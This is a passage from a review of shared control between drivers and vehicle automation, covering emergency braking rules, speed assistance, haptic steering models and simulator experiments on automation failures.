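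The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed the two-year delay, saying the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier the agency had been more optimistic. It cited IIHS tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 kilometers per hour on every run rose from 10 to 56 percent in one model year. A safety group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

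The 20 carmakers that made a voluntary pledge in 2016 had fitted basic automatic emergency braking to at least 95 percent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. American drivers therefore will not have to wait until 2031 for the basic technology, and the dispute is about how well it must perform. NHTSA projected that the full standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

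There is strong evidence that existing emergency braking systems reduce collisions with other vehicles. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. It reported in 2025 that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 percent in 2015–2017 models and by 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. As with stability control, these figures already include the effect of any adaptation by drivers.

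The results for pedestrians are weaker. The same project found only 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS had found 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on dark roads without street lighting. That matters because many pedestrian deaths happen at night.

False alarms are the clearest case of the driver losing control with no benefit to anyone. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truckers about the delay, drivers describe braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a curve. The agency has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, with 18 complaints of braking when nothing was in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, where the driver behind might not expect it. The November proposal includes a request for data on this risk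 in cars.

### Intelligent speed assistance

Drivers often exceed speed limits deliberately, so speed assistance is more likely than emergency braking to oppose what the driver wants. European law avoids most of this conflict by leaving the decision to the driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. In explaining them, the European Commission wrote that the driver is "always in full control of the driving speed".

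Carmakers can choose among four kinds of feedback. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, listed them when they were still in draft:

- a visual warning followed by a sound
- a visual warning followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
- a stiffer pedal alone
- a function that limits the speed itself

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted to exclude warning sounds and vibrations from Intelligent Speed Assistance because it considered them ineffective. It prefers systems that cut engine power at the speed limit, which drivers can override by pressing the accelerator harder, according to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*. Every type of system must also let the driver switch it off for the current journey. In most cars, the system only warns the driver, according to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can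 you turn it off?*

Many drivers do switch it off, and accuracy is part of the reason. For approval, a system must show the correct limit over 90 percent of the test distance. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and checked instead whether each one was right *whenever the limit changed*. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

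| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a long stretch of highway with one speed limit adds a lot of correct distance but few changes. Drivers are more likely to notice the changes.

Mandatory speed assistance has no crash studies comparable to those for stability control, and the large safety benefits cited for it are projections. In 2005, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that fitting every vehicle in Britain with a simple system that made it impossible to exceed the limit would prevent 20 percent of injury accidents and 37 percent of fatal ones. The EU adopted a much weaker intervention. In 2012, Frank Lai and Carsten reported that a limiter drivers could override greatly reduced very high speeds in a British trial, but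 that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was needed most. An optional limiter preserves the driver's control partly by giving up some of the expected safety benefit.

American states are taking the opposite approach with a small group of drivers. According to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*, Virginia's courts have been able to order limiters for extreme speeders since July 2026, and Maryland followed in October. Land Line's *Super speeders could soon lose control to new safety tech* (2026) reports that Washington State's program, which begins in 2029, will allow three overrides a month. With so few overrides, errors would matter more than they do in Europe. If a limiter were wrong at one speed-limit change in ten, like the best car in the Thatcham test, a driver who passed ten changes a day would meet about one error a day. Some errors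 would allow too high a speed, but others could hold the car well below the speed of surrounding traffic.

Whether a speed limiter reduces a driver's control depends on the alternative. Streetsblog Chicago's *Pritzker signed “Stop Super Speeders” law* (2026) describes an Illinois law, effective in 2028, that lets people who have lost their licenses for repeated extreme speeding apply to drive again if their car has a device that keeps it within the limit. These drivers have less control over speed than they would with an ordinary license, but unlike drivers under suspension, they can decide where and when to drive, which belongs to the strategic layer. This is a gain only for people who would have obeyed a suspension. The law's supporters say that 75 percent of suspended drivers nationally keep driving anyway, and the limiter would restrict those drivers if they installed it.

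### Do these systems count as shared control?

De Winter and colleagues disagree with one another about what these systems imply. Under their joint test, control is shared only if either the driver or the automation could do the task alone. Stability control fails this test because no driver can brake one wheel at a time. Anti-lock brakes fail for much the same reason, since a skilled driver can pump the pedal but cannot adjust four brakes separately many times a second.

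Abbink, who wants drivers and automation to share control through forces on the wheel and pedals, also sets aside automated emergency braking and steering. Abbink calls them "envelope protection" because they act only at the edge of what the car and driver can safely do. Emergency braking engages when it is too late for a human to respond, and it is useless for ordinary car-following. Abbink adds that it avoids the usual problems of automation because nobody presses the accelerator trusting the system to stop the car. On this view, its success has no bearing on whether a driver should hand over routine steering and speed control.

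De Winter replies that this is a "No true Scotsman" argument, which protects a general claim by redefining counterexamples so that they no longer count. Emergency braking takes control from the driver, and regulators mandate it because it saves lives. De Winter compares Abbink's argument to critics deciding that chess did not require real intelligence once a computer had beaten the world champion.

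De Winter is right to count emergency braking as traded control, since an attentive driver can brake for an obstacle. Only the timing is beyond human ability, and the system acts so late because its designers want to give the driver every chance to act first. Emergency braking is therefore a counterexample to the claim that traded control is always the wrong choice in cars.

But Abbink's point about inattention holds even if the label doesn't fit. Emergency braking reverses the usual roles in traded control, because the human drives and the machine monitors, which it can do without lapses in attention. A 50 percent reduction in rear-end crashes is good evidence for that arrangement, but little evidence about one in which the car steers for an hour while the driver supervises. The third author, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, gives another reason for caution. Emergency braking works well because its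 problem is simple. A crash is about to happen, and braking hard is nearly always the best response, whereas the best way to steer through city traffic is rarely so obvious.

Speed assistance is hard to classify as either traded or shared control. De Winter treats it as traded control and suggests enforcing it to make speeding impossible. But one version that European law permits stiffens the accelerator pedal, which is haptic shared control of a task any driver could manage alone.

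## A steering wheel turned by driver and motor together

A motorized steering wheel can share control for the whole journey, whereas an accelerator pedal that stiffens at the speed limit shares it only when the driver is about to speed. A computer works out a suitable steering angle, and a motor on the steering column turns the wheel toward it. The driver turns the same wheel toward the angle they prefer, and can follow the motor or push against it. Most research on haptic shared control in cars concerns the steering wheel, and the forces are simple enough that Hancock's idea of a team-mate can be written as an equation.

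### The horse and its rider

The guiding metaphor for this work came from aviation. By the end of the twentieth century, computers flew airliners for much of a journey, and pilots often asked what the automation was doing. Some control sticks were connected only to springs, so a pilot couldn't feel what the other pilot or the control surfaces were doing. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) proposed the horse as a metaphor, meant to do for vehicles what the desktop had done for personal computers.

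They imagine a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to keep stopping in a crowded park to read a map. A police officer on horseback can ride through the same crowd while looking elsewhere, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the officer can feel through the saddle and reins what it is doing. The rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein and lets it pick its own path on a loose one. Similarly, a driver or pilot might take more direct command of a vehicle by gripping an active joystick more tightly.

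A rider who leaves some of the detailed direction to the horse can read the map. In terms of the three layers of driving, the rider gives up some operational control but is better able to plan the route, so control through the rein is not zero-sum, even though it can look that way.

Flemisch and colleagues caution that riding takes substantial training, that horses need watching even on routine rides, and that it would be premature to expect engineers to build anything as intelligent as a horse. They also recall that the winged horse Pegasus threw its rider. In the debate with Abbink, de Winter objects that riding may be the most dangerous recreational activity.

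*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) collects other metaphors, including a flight instructor whose controls are linked to the student's, two people carrying an object, and a parent steadying a child's bicycle. The metaphors differ on who is in charge. In the horse metaphor the driver is the rider, who commands the horse, but in the bicycle metaphor the driver is the child. Marcano and colleagues conclude that a car should follow the driver's intention unless doing so is unsafe, and should assist in proportion to the risk. On that principle, the driver has authority over the automation in easy conditions, and this reverses when conditions are dangerous.

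### A motor that acts like a light spring

Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005) describes a test of a shared steering wheel in a simple driving simulator. The computer picked a point on the road's centerline 10 meters ahead and calculated the steering angle that would take the front wheels toward it. Whenever the steering wheel was at a different angle, the motor pushed it toward the calculated angle like a spring. The torque, or turning force, grew by 1.2 newton-meters per radian of difference (about 0.02 per degree), up to a maximum of 0.82 newton-meters. A weight of less than half a kilogram hanging from the side of an ordinary steering wheel's rim would exert the same torque, so any driver could overpower the motor.

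Eleven people followed the centerline at a constant 15 miles per hour, with and without the motor. Each run had 30 obstacles on the centerline. The computer had no information about them, so the driver had to steer around each one while the motor pulled the wheel back toward the centerline.

Between obstacles, the motor reduced the drivers' deviation from the line by 30 percent. But the share of obstacles they hit rose from 0.57 to 2.8 percent, or from about 2 collisions to about 9 in total across all drivers. In a second test, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses that drivers requested by pressing a key. With the motor on, they needed 29 percent fewer glimpses and followed the line better, but hit 6.4 percent of the obstacles instead of 1.8 percent. In a third test, drivers also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. They responded 18 milliseconds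 faster with the motor on, and the increase in collisions was not statistically significant.

The motor therefore helped drivers follow its path but hindered them when they needed to steer differently. Griffiths and Gillespie regard the extra collisions as a natural consequence of a system that follows a path without detecting obstacles on it.

### Blending inputs

Engineers can also combine the two inputs in software. The weighted average from the first section, with new letters, is:

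u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here h is the driver's input, a is the automation's, and α is the driver's weight. Wang, Na and colleagues explain in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) that α can be fixed or can change during the drive, for example with the driver's state.

Blending suits steer-by-wire cars, in which the steering wheel sends an electronic signal and has no mechanical connection to the front wheels. A driver in such a car could turn the wheel far enough for a sharp swerve but get a gentle one, and wouldn't feel why through the wheel unless engineers added force feedback. In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the car always follows the angle of the steering wheel, whether the driver or the motor turned it. Marcano and colleagues point out that the driver of a mechanically connected car can override the motor by pushing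 hard enough, whereas software can override the driver in a steer-by-wire car.

### Two springs on one wheel

A simplified model shows what changes when driver and motor combine forces instead of commands. Suppose the driver's arms act as a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle θh with stiffness Kh, and the motor acts as a spring that pulls it toward θa with stiffness Ka. A disturbance, such as a rut in the road, adds a torque d. The wheel comes to rest at the angle θ where the three torques cancel:

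Kh(θh − θ) + Ka(θa − θ) + d = 0

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (Khθh + Kaθa + d) / (Kh + Ka)

The table applies this formula to invented stiffnesses, in newton-meters per degree. In the column for different aims, the driver pulls toward 10 degrees left, the motor pulls toward straight ahead, and there is no disturbance. In the last column, both pull toward the same angle and a disturbance of 1.2 newton-meters pushes the wheel away from it.

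| Situation | Kh | Ka | Driver's weight | Angle when aims differ | Deviation when aims agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 10° | 4° |
| Weak motor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 7.5° | 3° |
| Strong motor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 5° | 2° |
| Strong motor, driver tenses arms | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 7.5° | 1° |

The driver's weight is Kh/(Kh + Ka) and the motor's is Ka/(Kh + Ka). These add up to one, as in blending, so haptic shared control does not remove the trade-off in authority. A stronger motor moves the wheel further from where the driver wants it whenever the motor's target angle differs from the driver's.

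But the total stiffness, Kh + Ka, is not fixed. When the driver and motor are pulling toward the same angle, adding the strong motor halves how far the rut moves the wheel away from it. The driver's share of authority also falls by half, yet they have better control of the car. The second and fourth rows have the same shares, but the rut moves the wheel three times as far in the second. A percentage of authority therefore doesn't measure how firmly the driver and motor together hold the wheel.

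When the driver and motor pull toward different angles, extra stiffness still resists disturbances, but it holds the wheel near an angle that matches neither. To keep the wheel at 10 degrees against the motor, the driver must supply 1 newton-meter with the weak motor and 3 with the strong one. Griffiths and Gillespie describe the same dilemma for designers, since a stiff spring counters gusts and sloping roads well but may be hard for a driver to overpower.

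### Shifting authority by changing stiffness

Drivers can increase their own stiffness by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing opposing muscles. Software can change the motor's stiffness, even during a maneuver. The added resistance of a stiffer motor can indicate to the driver how confident the system is in its chosen path.

In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020) designed a controller that continuously adjusts the motor's stiffness and damping. Their model includes the inertia of the driver's arms, the wheel and the motor, which the illustration above leaves out. The controller uses short-term predictions to keep three quantities small: the gap between the steering angle and the driver's intended angle, its gap from the automation's intended angle, and the torque between driver and motor, a measure of their disagreement.

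In simulations of steering around an obstacle, the controller softened the motor when authority was supposed to pass to the driver, which reduced the disagreement. It stiffened the motor when the driver wasn't steering enough to avoid the obstacle. Izadi and Ghasemi describe each shift as raising one side's authority and lowering the other's. They simulated the driver too, so their results don't show whether real people would notice or accept the change in stiffness.

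Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, measures who is leading without dividing authority into shares. The method multiplies each party's torque by the car's sideways velocity and averages the result over a short period. The result is positive if the party is pushing the way the car is moving. If both results are positive, the driver is leading and the system is cooperating. If the driver's is positive and the system's is negative, the driver is leading against resistance, as when someone changes lanes while the motor pulls toward the old one.

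Both parties can score highly at once, so the measure has no zero-sum trade-off built in. But it does not capture the kind of joint gain shown in the last column of the table. If driver and motor together keep a car perfectly straight in a crosswind, the car's sideways speed is zero, and so are both scores.

### Steering as a game

The spring model takes the stiffnesses and target angles as given, but game theory can model how each party chooses its steering in response to the other. In papers from 2013 onward, the Cambridge engineers Xiaoxiang Na and David Cole treated the driver and an automatic steering controller as two players. Each player tries to minimize a combination of its distance from its target path and its steering effort.

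In a *non-cooperative* model, each player minimizes only its own cost while allowing for what the other does. One possible outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own steering. In a Stackelberg game, one player leads and the other responds. Non-cooperative players need not be opponents and may even have the same target. In a *cooperative* model, both players steer to minimize a weighted sum of their costs, so the controller also takes account of the path the driver wants.

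An example, again with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose the car's steering angle is the sum of the two inputs. Each player's cost is the square of the difference between the car's angle and that player's target angle, plus the square of the player's own input. The driver's target is 10 degrees left and the automation's is 10 degrees right. At the Nash equilibrium, the driver steers 10 degrees left and the automation steers 10 degrees right, so the car goes straight and each player's cost is 10² + 10² = 200. In the cooperative solution with equal weights, neither steers. The car still goes straight, but each player's cost is 100.

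Even players with opposite targets are therefore not in a zero-sum game, because both save effort by not fighting each other. But both solutions would steer the car into the stalled truck from the first section, because the cost formula has no term for it.

Such models also assume that the players know a good deal about each other's targets and costs. A real car has to estimate the driver's intentions from their steering and other signals. In their review, Marcano and colleagues found that controllers with a model of the driver had fewer conflicts at the wheel.

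### What happened in routine driving

In 2012, Mark Mulder and colleagues compared three ways of following a road with mild curves in a simulator: the driver alone, the guidance system with nobody holding the wheel, and the two together. According to de Winter and colleagues, the largest departures from the lane center were smaller when driver and system steered together than when either steered alone. Abbink, who took part in the experiment, cites it as a case in which the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

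An experiment that Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter published in 2015 bears on this claim. Thirty-two people drove along a 3.6-meter-wide lane at a fixed 100 kilometers per hour, with no guidance, normal guidance or double-strength guidance. The researchers also calculated how far the car would stray if the driver let go of the wheel.

| Guidance | Mean distance from lane center, driver and motor together | The same, motor alone | Driver's mean torque |
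|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 cm (driver alone) | – | 0.64 N·m |
| Normal | 16.3 cm | 28.8 cm | 0.85 N·m |
| Double strength | 14.4 cm | 15.8 cm | 0.93 N·m |

With normal guidance, driver and motor together kept the car closer to the center of the lane than either did alone. This is good evidence of a joint gain in ordinary steering rather than in an emergency. With guidance twice as strong, the motor alone did better than the unaided driver, and adding the driver improved the motor's result by only 1.4 centimeters. A strong enough motor would make the driver almost unnecessary on such an easy road. De Winter argues similarly in the debate that if the goal were accurate lane-keeping, there would be no need to involve a human.

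The motor also steered toward the lane center, which was not necessarily where the driver wanted to be. Many people like to cut slightly to the inside of a curve, and a pull toward the center interferes with that. The torques suggest that this happened, because drivers on average pushed harder with the motor than without it, rather than relaxing as the motor did more. Some drivers resisted the strong guidance, while others almost released the wheel. Even so, drivers reported a lower workload with guidance.

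Both of these experiments left out a choice that real drivers have, because the car's speed was fixed. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their own speed on a simulated road 13.9 kilometers long. The lane was 2.2 meters wide and the car 1.8 meters, which left 20 centimeters on each side before it touched a row of cones. The researchers asked participants to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible. Everyone drove once without guidance and once with each of three designs:

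- *Continuous guidance* pulled toward the lane center at all times.
- *Fading guidance* was the same up to 125 kilometers per hour, then weakened and disappeared at 130.
- *Bandwidth guidance* came on only when the computer predicted that the car would be more than 20 centimeters off center.

| Design | Mean speed | Mean distance from lane center | Time outside the lane | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
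| No guidance | 105.7 km/h | 8.7 cm | 7.2% | 48 |
| Continuous | 113.3 km/h | 7.4 cm | 3.4% | 33 |
| Fading | 106.4 km/h | 7.4 cm | 3.3% | 33 |
| Bandwidth | 108.3 km/h | 8.6 cm | 3.9% | 42 |

Continuous guidance improved the average lane position by only 1.3 centimeters, but it halved the time spent outside the lane. Drivers used part of this benefit to drive 7.6 kilometers per hour faster, which gives a car about 15 percent more energy in a crash. This is behavioral adaptation, and as with the Munich taxi drivers who had anti-lock brakes, better control did not necessarily make these drivers safer.

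The experiment gives mixed evidence on safety. Despite the higher speed, the car typically had more time before it would leave its lane with continuous guidance than without it. However, the two largest errors in a sharp final bend occurred with continuous guidance, when drivers entered the bend at 135 and 117 kilometers per hour. Two drivers are too few to establish a pattern. The road had no traffic or obstacles, so driving fast was unlikely to cause problems before that bend.

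Fading guidance almost eliminated the increase in speed, although 14 of the 24 drivers never reached the speed at which it began to weaken. They had felt the guidance disappear during a practice run, and knowing that it would disappear again was apparently enough to keep their speed down. Drivers could still choose any speed, but they lost the help with steering at high speed. To get the same effect on slower roads, a carmaker would have to set a lower threshold for each road.

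Bandwidth guidance was inactive for 84 percent of the driving time, so drivers mostly steered alone. It reduced the time outside the lane nearly as much as the other designs did, but had no clear effect on average position or workload. In the spring model, Ka is zero until the car approaches the edge of the lane. The driver keeps full authority over small choices, such as position within the lane, but gets no steady help with wind and ruts.

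All these results come from short sessions in simulators. In 2020, Marcano and colleagues found few tests of shared steering in real vehicles. Many cars now on sale have some form of steering guidance, but how the driver and motor interact depends on each manufacturer's design.

### Does guidance build skill or erode it?

A driver who steers with help every day might get more practice than one who only watches, or might learn to depend on the help. Abbink expects shared control to preserve skill because the driver never stops steering. De Winter cites the *guidance hypothesis* from research on how people learn movements. According to this hypothesis, physically guiding a learner can hamper learning because the learner comes to rely on the guidance instead of their own sense of error. De Winter also thinks that moving between cars with and without guidance could be worse for skill than traded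 control, because the steering wheel would feel different each time. No long-term study of drivers has settled the question, and De Winter calls the claim that shared control harms skill less speculative.

Wada reports an experiment in which guidance appears to have built skill. Eighteen people aged 19 to 23, who all drove less than once a month, practiced reverse parking in a simulator. Six received no guidance, six moderate guidance and six strong guidance. Everyone first parked ten times unaided. The two guided groups then had guidance for ten attempts, while the third group continued unaided. Finally, everyone parked six more times without guidance, three times from a fixed starting position and three times choosing where to begin reversing.

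Both guided groups followed the ideal path more closely while they had help. When they later parked unaided from the fixed position, they still did better than at the outset. Only the strongly guided group was still significantly better when drivers chose their own starting point. The group without guidance did not improve significantly. Drivers who had improved most during guidance also tended to improve most afterward, the opposite of what one would expect if they had merely relied on the motor.

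The design of the guidance may explain part of this. The motor's torque was proportional to the car's distance from the ideal path, so it decreased as the driver improved. Wada also recommends systems that cannot complete the maneuver alone, because the driver then has to participate actively. A motor that can keep the car in its lane by itself gives the driver less reason to participate.

The experiment has limits. The groups were small, the parking space and surrounding cars never changed, and the researchers told participants to follow the motor and not oppose it. It also tested beginners learning a difficult maneuver, whereas most people who use lane guidance already know how to steer along a highway, so they have less to learn and more existing skill that they could lose.

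Occasional feedback may be a safer way to teach. In a 2011 experiment by Stefan de Groot and colleagues, the driver's seat vibrated whenever the car was more than half a meter from the lane center. When these drivers later drove without the vibration, they kept their lane better than drivers who had never had it. This was not shared control, because the vibration supplied information but no steering force. Bandwidth guidance, however, also leaves drivers alone until they make a sizable error.

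Research on other tasks suggests that people lose steering-like skills slowly and recover them quickly. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model airplane level and pointed straight ahead. After a break of one or two years, they performed worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. A similar amount of practice might prepare someone to drive an older car, but a driver whose guidance stopped working just before a bend would have no time to practice.

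## Experiments in which driver and automation disagree or one of them fails

*Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a German Aerospace Center experiment on what drivers do when the automation fails in a bend. Ten people aged 18 to 59 drove a winding simulated road with a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour. They steered with a motorized sidestick, and two of the settings imitated the tight and loose reins of the horse metaphor. On the loose rein, strong forces kept the car in its lane, but the driver still had to push a little in curves. In the fully automated setting, the driver could let go of the sidestick.

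At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five drivers in the fully automated setting left the road, while all five in the loose-rein setting stayed on it, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. If five of the ten drivers would have left the road in either setting, chance would have put all five in the same group about once in 126 times.

A warning sounded in the original experiment, although Abbink later cited the result as a *silent failure*, an automation error that comes with no warning to the driver. The warning makes the result look worse for full automation, because the drivers were alerted and still left the road. But Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and urged caution. The curve also favored the loose rein, because that setting already required drivers to steer there. On a straight road they might have been less ready.

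The same experiment shows why people want full automation. Drivers also did a visual search task, completing an average of 6.6 searches when driving manually and 35.2 when the car drove itself.

Sharing control can also ease the return from automated to manual driving. In *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, 30 people in a simulator did something else while the car drove itself, then had to take over and steer around a stationary car 5 or 7 seconds ahead, both with and without haptic help. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), an article on a comparison by Delft University of Technology and the simulator company Cruden, reports that shared control improved safety and driver performance, but that the help needs to adapt to the urgency and the driver's intentions.

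### Obstacles that only one of them can detect

Automation can also compensate for a driver, as the drivers in the German experiment had to do for the automation. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested both cases. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at a fixed 36 kilometers per hour past ten obstacles per run. Six obstacles were visible to the driver and known to the automation, two were invisible to the driver, and two were unknown to the automation. The driver had about four seconds to avoid each visible obstacle.

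Bhardwaj and colleagues compared three ways of dividing authority. In *Active Safety*, the person drove and the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In *Autopilot*, the automation drove and the person could take over by pressing a button. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both turned the wheel throughout. The table gives the percentage of obstacles hit.

| Arrangement | Both could detect it | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | All obstacles |
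|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Automation alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Active Safety | 1.5% | 28.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Autopilot | 2.5% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Haptic shared control | 0.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Every combination of driver and automation did far better than either alone. If control means the ability to get past obstacles, this is a large joint gain. Autopilot achieved most of that gain without both steering at once.

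Active Safety performed worst with obstacles that the driver could not see. When the motor began to steer around one, many drivers saw no reason for the swerve and would not let go of the wheel. They had enough control authority to override the maneuver, and they hit the obstacle.

The combinations also produced a new kind of error. Driver and automation each avoided every obstacle they could detect when working alone, but together they hit 9 of the 594 that both could detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the second party to a back-seat driver who causes mistakes while trying to prevent them.

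The paper concludes that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The best evidence for this is that drivers went around the obstacles more tightly with shared control than with either alternative. There were also fewer collisions with shared control than with Autopilot (6 against 10), but the overall difference among the three arrangements was not statistically significant, so the collision counts do not establish the conclusion.

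The experiment probably made Autopilot look better than it would in real driving. Participants knew that the automation would miss two obstacles per run, and some kind of fault occurred about every 20 seconds, so they had good reason to stay alert. On a real highway, hours may pass without a fault. In the experiment, the driver and the automation could also each detect any obstacle that the other couldn't, whereas on a real road fog or darkness can hide the same pedestrian from both the driver and the camera.

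### Swerving with one second to spare

Four seconds is long enough for a driver to look, decide and steer. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave drivers about one second. Forty-eight people in their twenties drove a simulated car at a fixed 60 kilometers per hour. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles suddenly entered the lane and stopped, and the automation swerved left around them.

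The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 16. In the *decoupled* group, the computer ignored the driver's steering during the swerve, which is possible only in a steer-by-wire car. Drivers in the other two groups shared the wheel with a motor, which was strong for one group and weak for the other. The strong motor had a stiffness of about 0.32 newton-meters per degree and the weak one about 0.10, close to the values invented for the earlier spring model.

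The automation worked correctly for eight obstacles per driver, then failed in the final trial. For half of each group it was *idle* and did nothing to avoid a real obstacle. For the other half it was *adversarial* and steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Steering | Collisions, automation correct | Collisions, automation idle | Collisions, automation adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
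| Decoupled | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, any influence from the driver made the outcome worse. When it steered into traffic, the driver was the only protection, but the strong motor left the driver too little influence over the steering. Drivers in the strong-motor group said they recognized the error but could not overpower the motor in time. The differences among groups were statistically significant for correct and adversarial automation, but not for idle automation.

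In this experiment, authority was zero-sum. A stiffer motor made the driver's mistakes less harmful and the automation's mistakes more harmful. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the stiffness with the system's confidence, so that the motor is stiffer when the system has better data. This would not help when the system is confident but wrong.

The experiment had no group that drove without automation, so it does not show directly how much the weak motor helped. Drivers with the weak motor hit 25 percent of obstacles in the idle trials, when the motor did nothing, and 23 percent when it worked. The help may have made almost no difference, but eight idle trials are too few to be sure. The researchers had also told all the drivers that the automation would always help, which may have slowed their reactions when it did not.

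### How reliable must the automation be?

In the Delft debate, De Winter uses these results to argue for letting the automation steer alone. Suppose it acts correctly in a fraction r of emergencies and adversarially in the rest. If c is the collision rate with correct automation and f the rate with adversarial automation, then:

collisions per 1,000 emergencies = 1,000 × [rc + (1 − r)f]

For the strong motor at 99 percent reliability, this gives 1,000 × [0.99 × 6/128 + 0.01 × 7/8], or 55 collisions. De Winter and colleagues report 10 collisions for decoupled steering and 228 for the weak motor at the same reliability. The table extends the calculation to other reliabilities.

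| Reliability | Decoupled | Strong motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 47 | 227 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 95% | 50 | 88 | 234 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

De Winter notes that decoupled steering still does best at 75 percent, but the three figures are nearly equal there, and their order reverses just below that level. As the percentage falls, the weak motor overtakes the strong one at 73.6 percent and decoupled steering at 73.4 percent. The strong motor overtakes decoupled steering at 72.7 percent.

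The crossing points are imprecise because each adversarial rate comes from eight drivers. Three collisions in eight trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. The crossing points also depend on the type of fault. If all the faults were idle instead of adversarial, the strong motor would beat decoupled steering at any reliability below 84 percent.

A more serious problem is that the adversarial swerves happened when there was no emergency, so they cannot be counted as a percentage of emergencies. A real system could swerve wrongly at any moment of ordinary driving, which is far more common than emergencies.

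The calculation changes if we count false swerves separately. Suppose the automation handles every real emergency correctly, and let n be the number of false swerves per real emergency. Decoupled steering then leads to n collisions per emergency, and the weak motor leads to 0.227 + 0.375n. These are equal when n is about 0.36. If a driver meets one real emergency every ten years, decoupled steering leads to fewer collisions only if false swerves occur less often than about once every 28 years.

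That threshold assumes every false swerve meets oncoming traffic, as in the experiment. If only one in ten did, decoupled steering would be better as long as false swerves happened less than about once every three years. Either way, deciding whether decoupled steering is better requires a rate of false alarms per year or per kilometer as well as a success rate in emergencies.

De Winter's estimate also treats all collisions as equally bad, although hitting an oncoming car is usually worse for the occupants than hitting a deer. It omits the option of no automated emergency steering. If the 2 collisions in 8 idle trials with the weak motor are representative, unaided drivers would have about 250 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. Under De Winter's assumptions, decoupled steering would then be best above 75 percent reliability, no automation would be best below it, and neither shared design would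 be best at any reliability.

### Disagreements in ordinary maneuvers

Most disagreements between driver and automation are less dramatic. Petermeijer describes a test-track study, then unpublished, in which the same steering algorithm guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With haptic shared control, they could steer further out while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against it. Petermeijer expects drivers to find both annoying, and reports that they preferred the shared version under the conditions tested. This is the only one of these experiments that used a real car, but the debate includes no figures from it.

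George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged a similar disagreement with higher stakes. They studied *meaningful human control*, the standard that a system should respond to relevant human reasons and its behavior should be traceable to a responsible human. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 kilometers per hour. They repeatedly had to enter the opposite lane to pass slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming ones.

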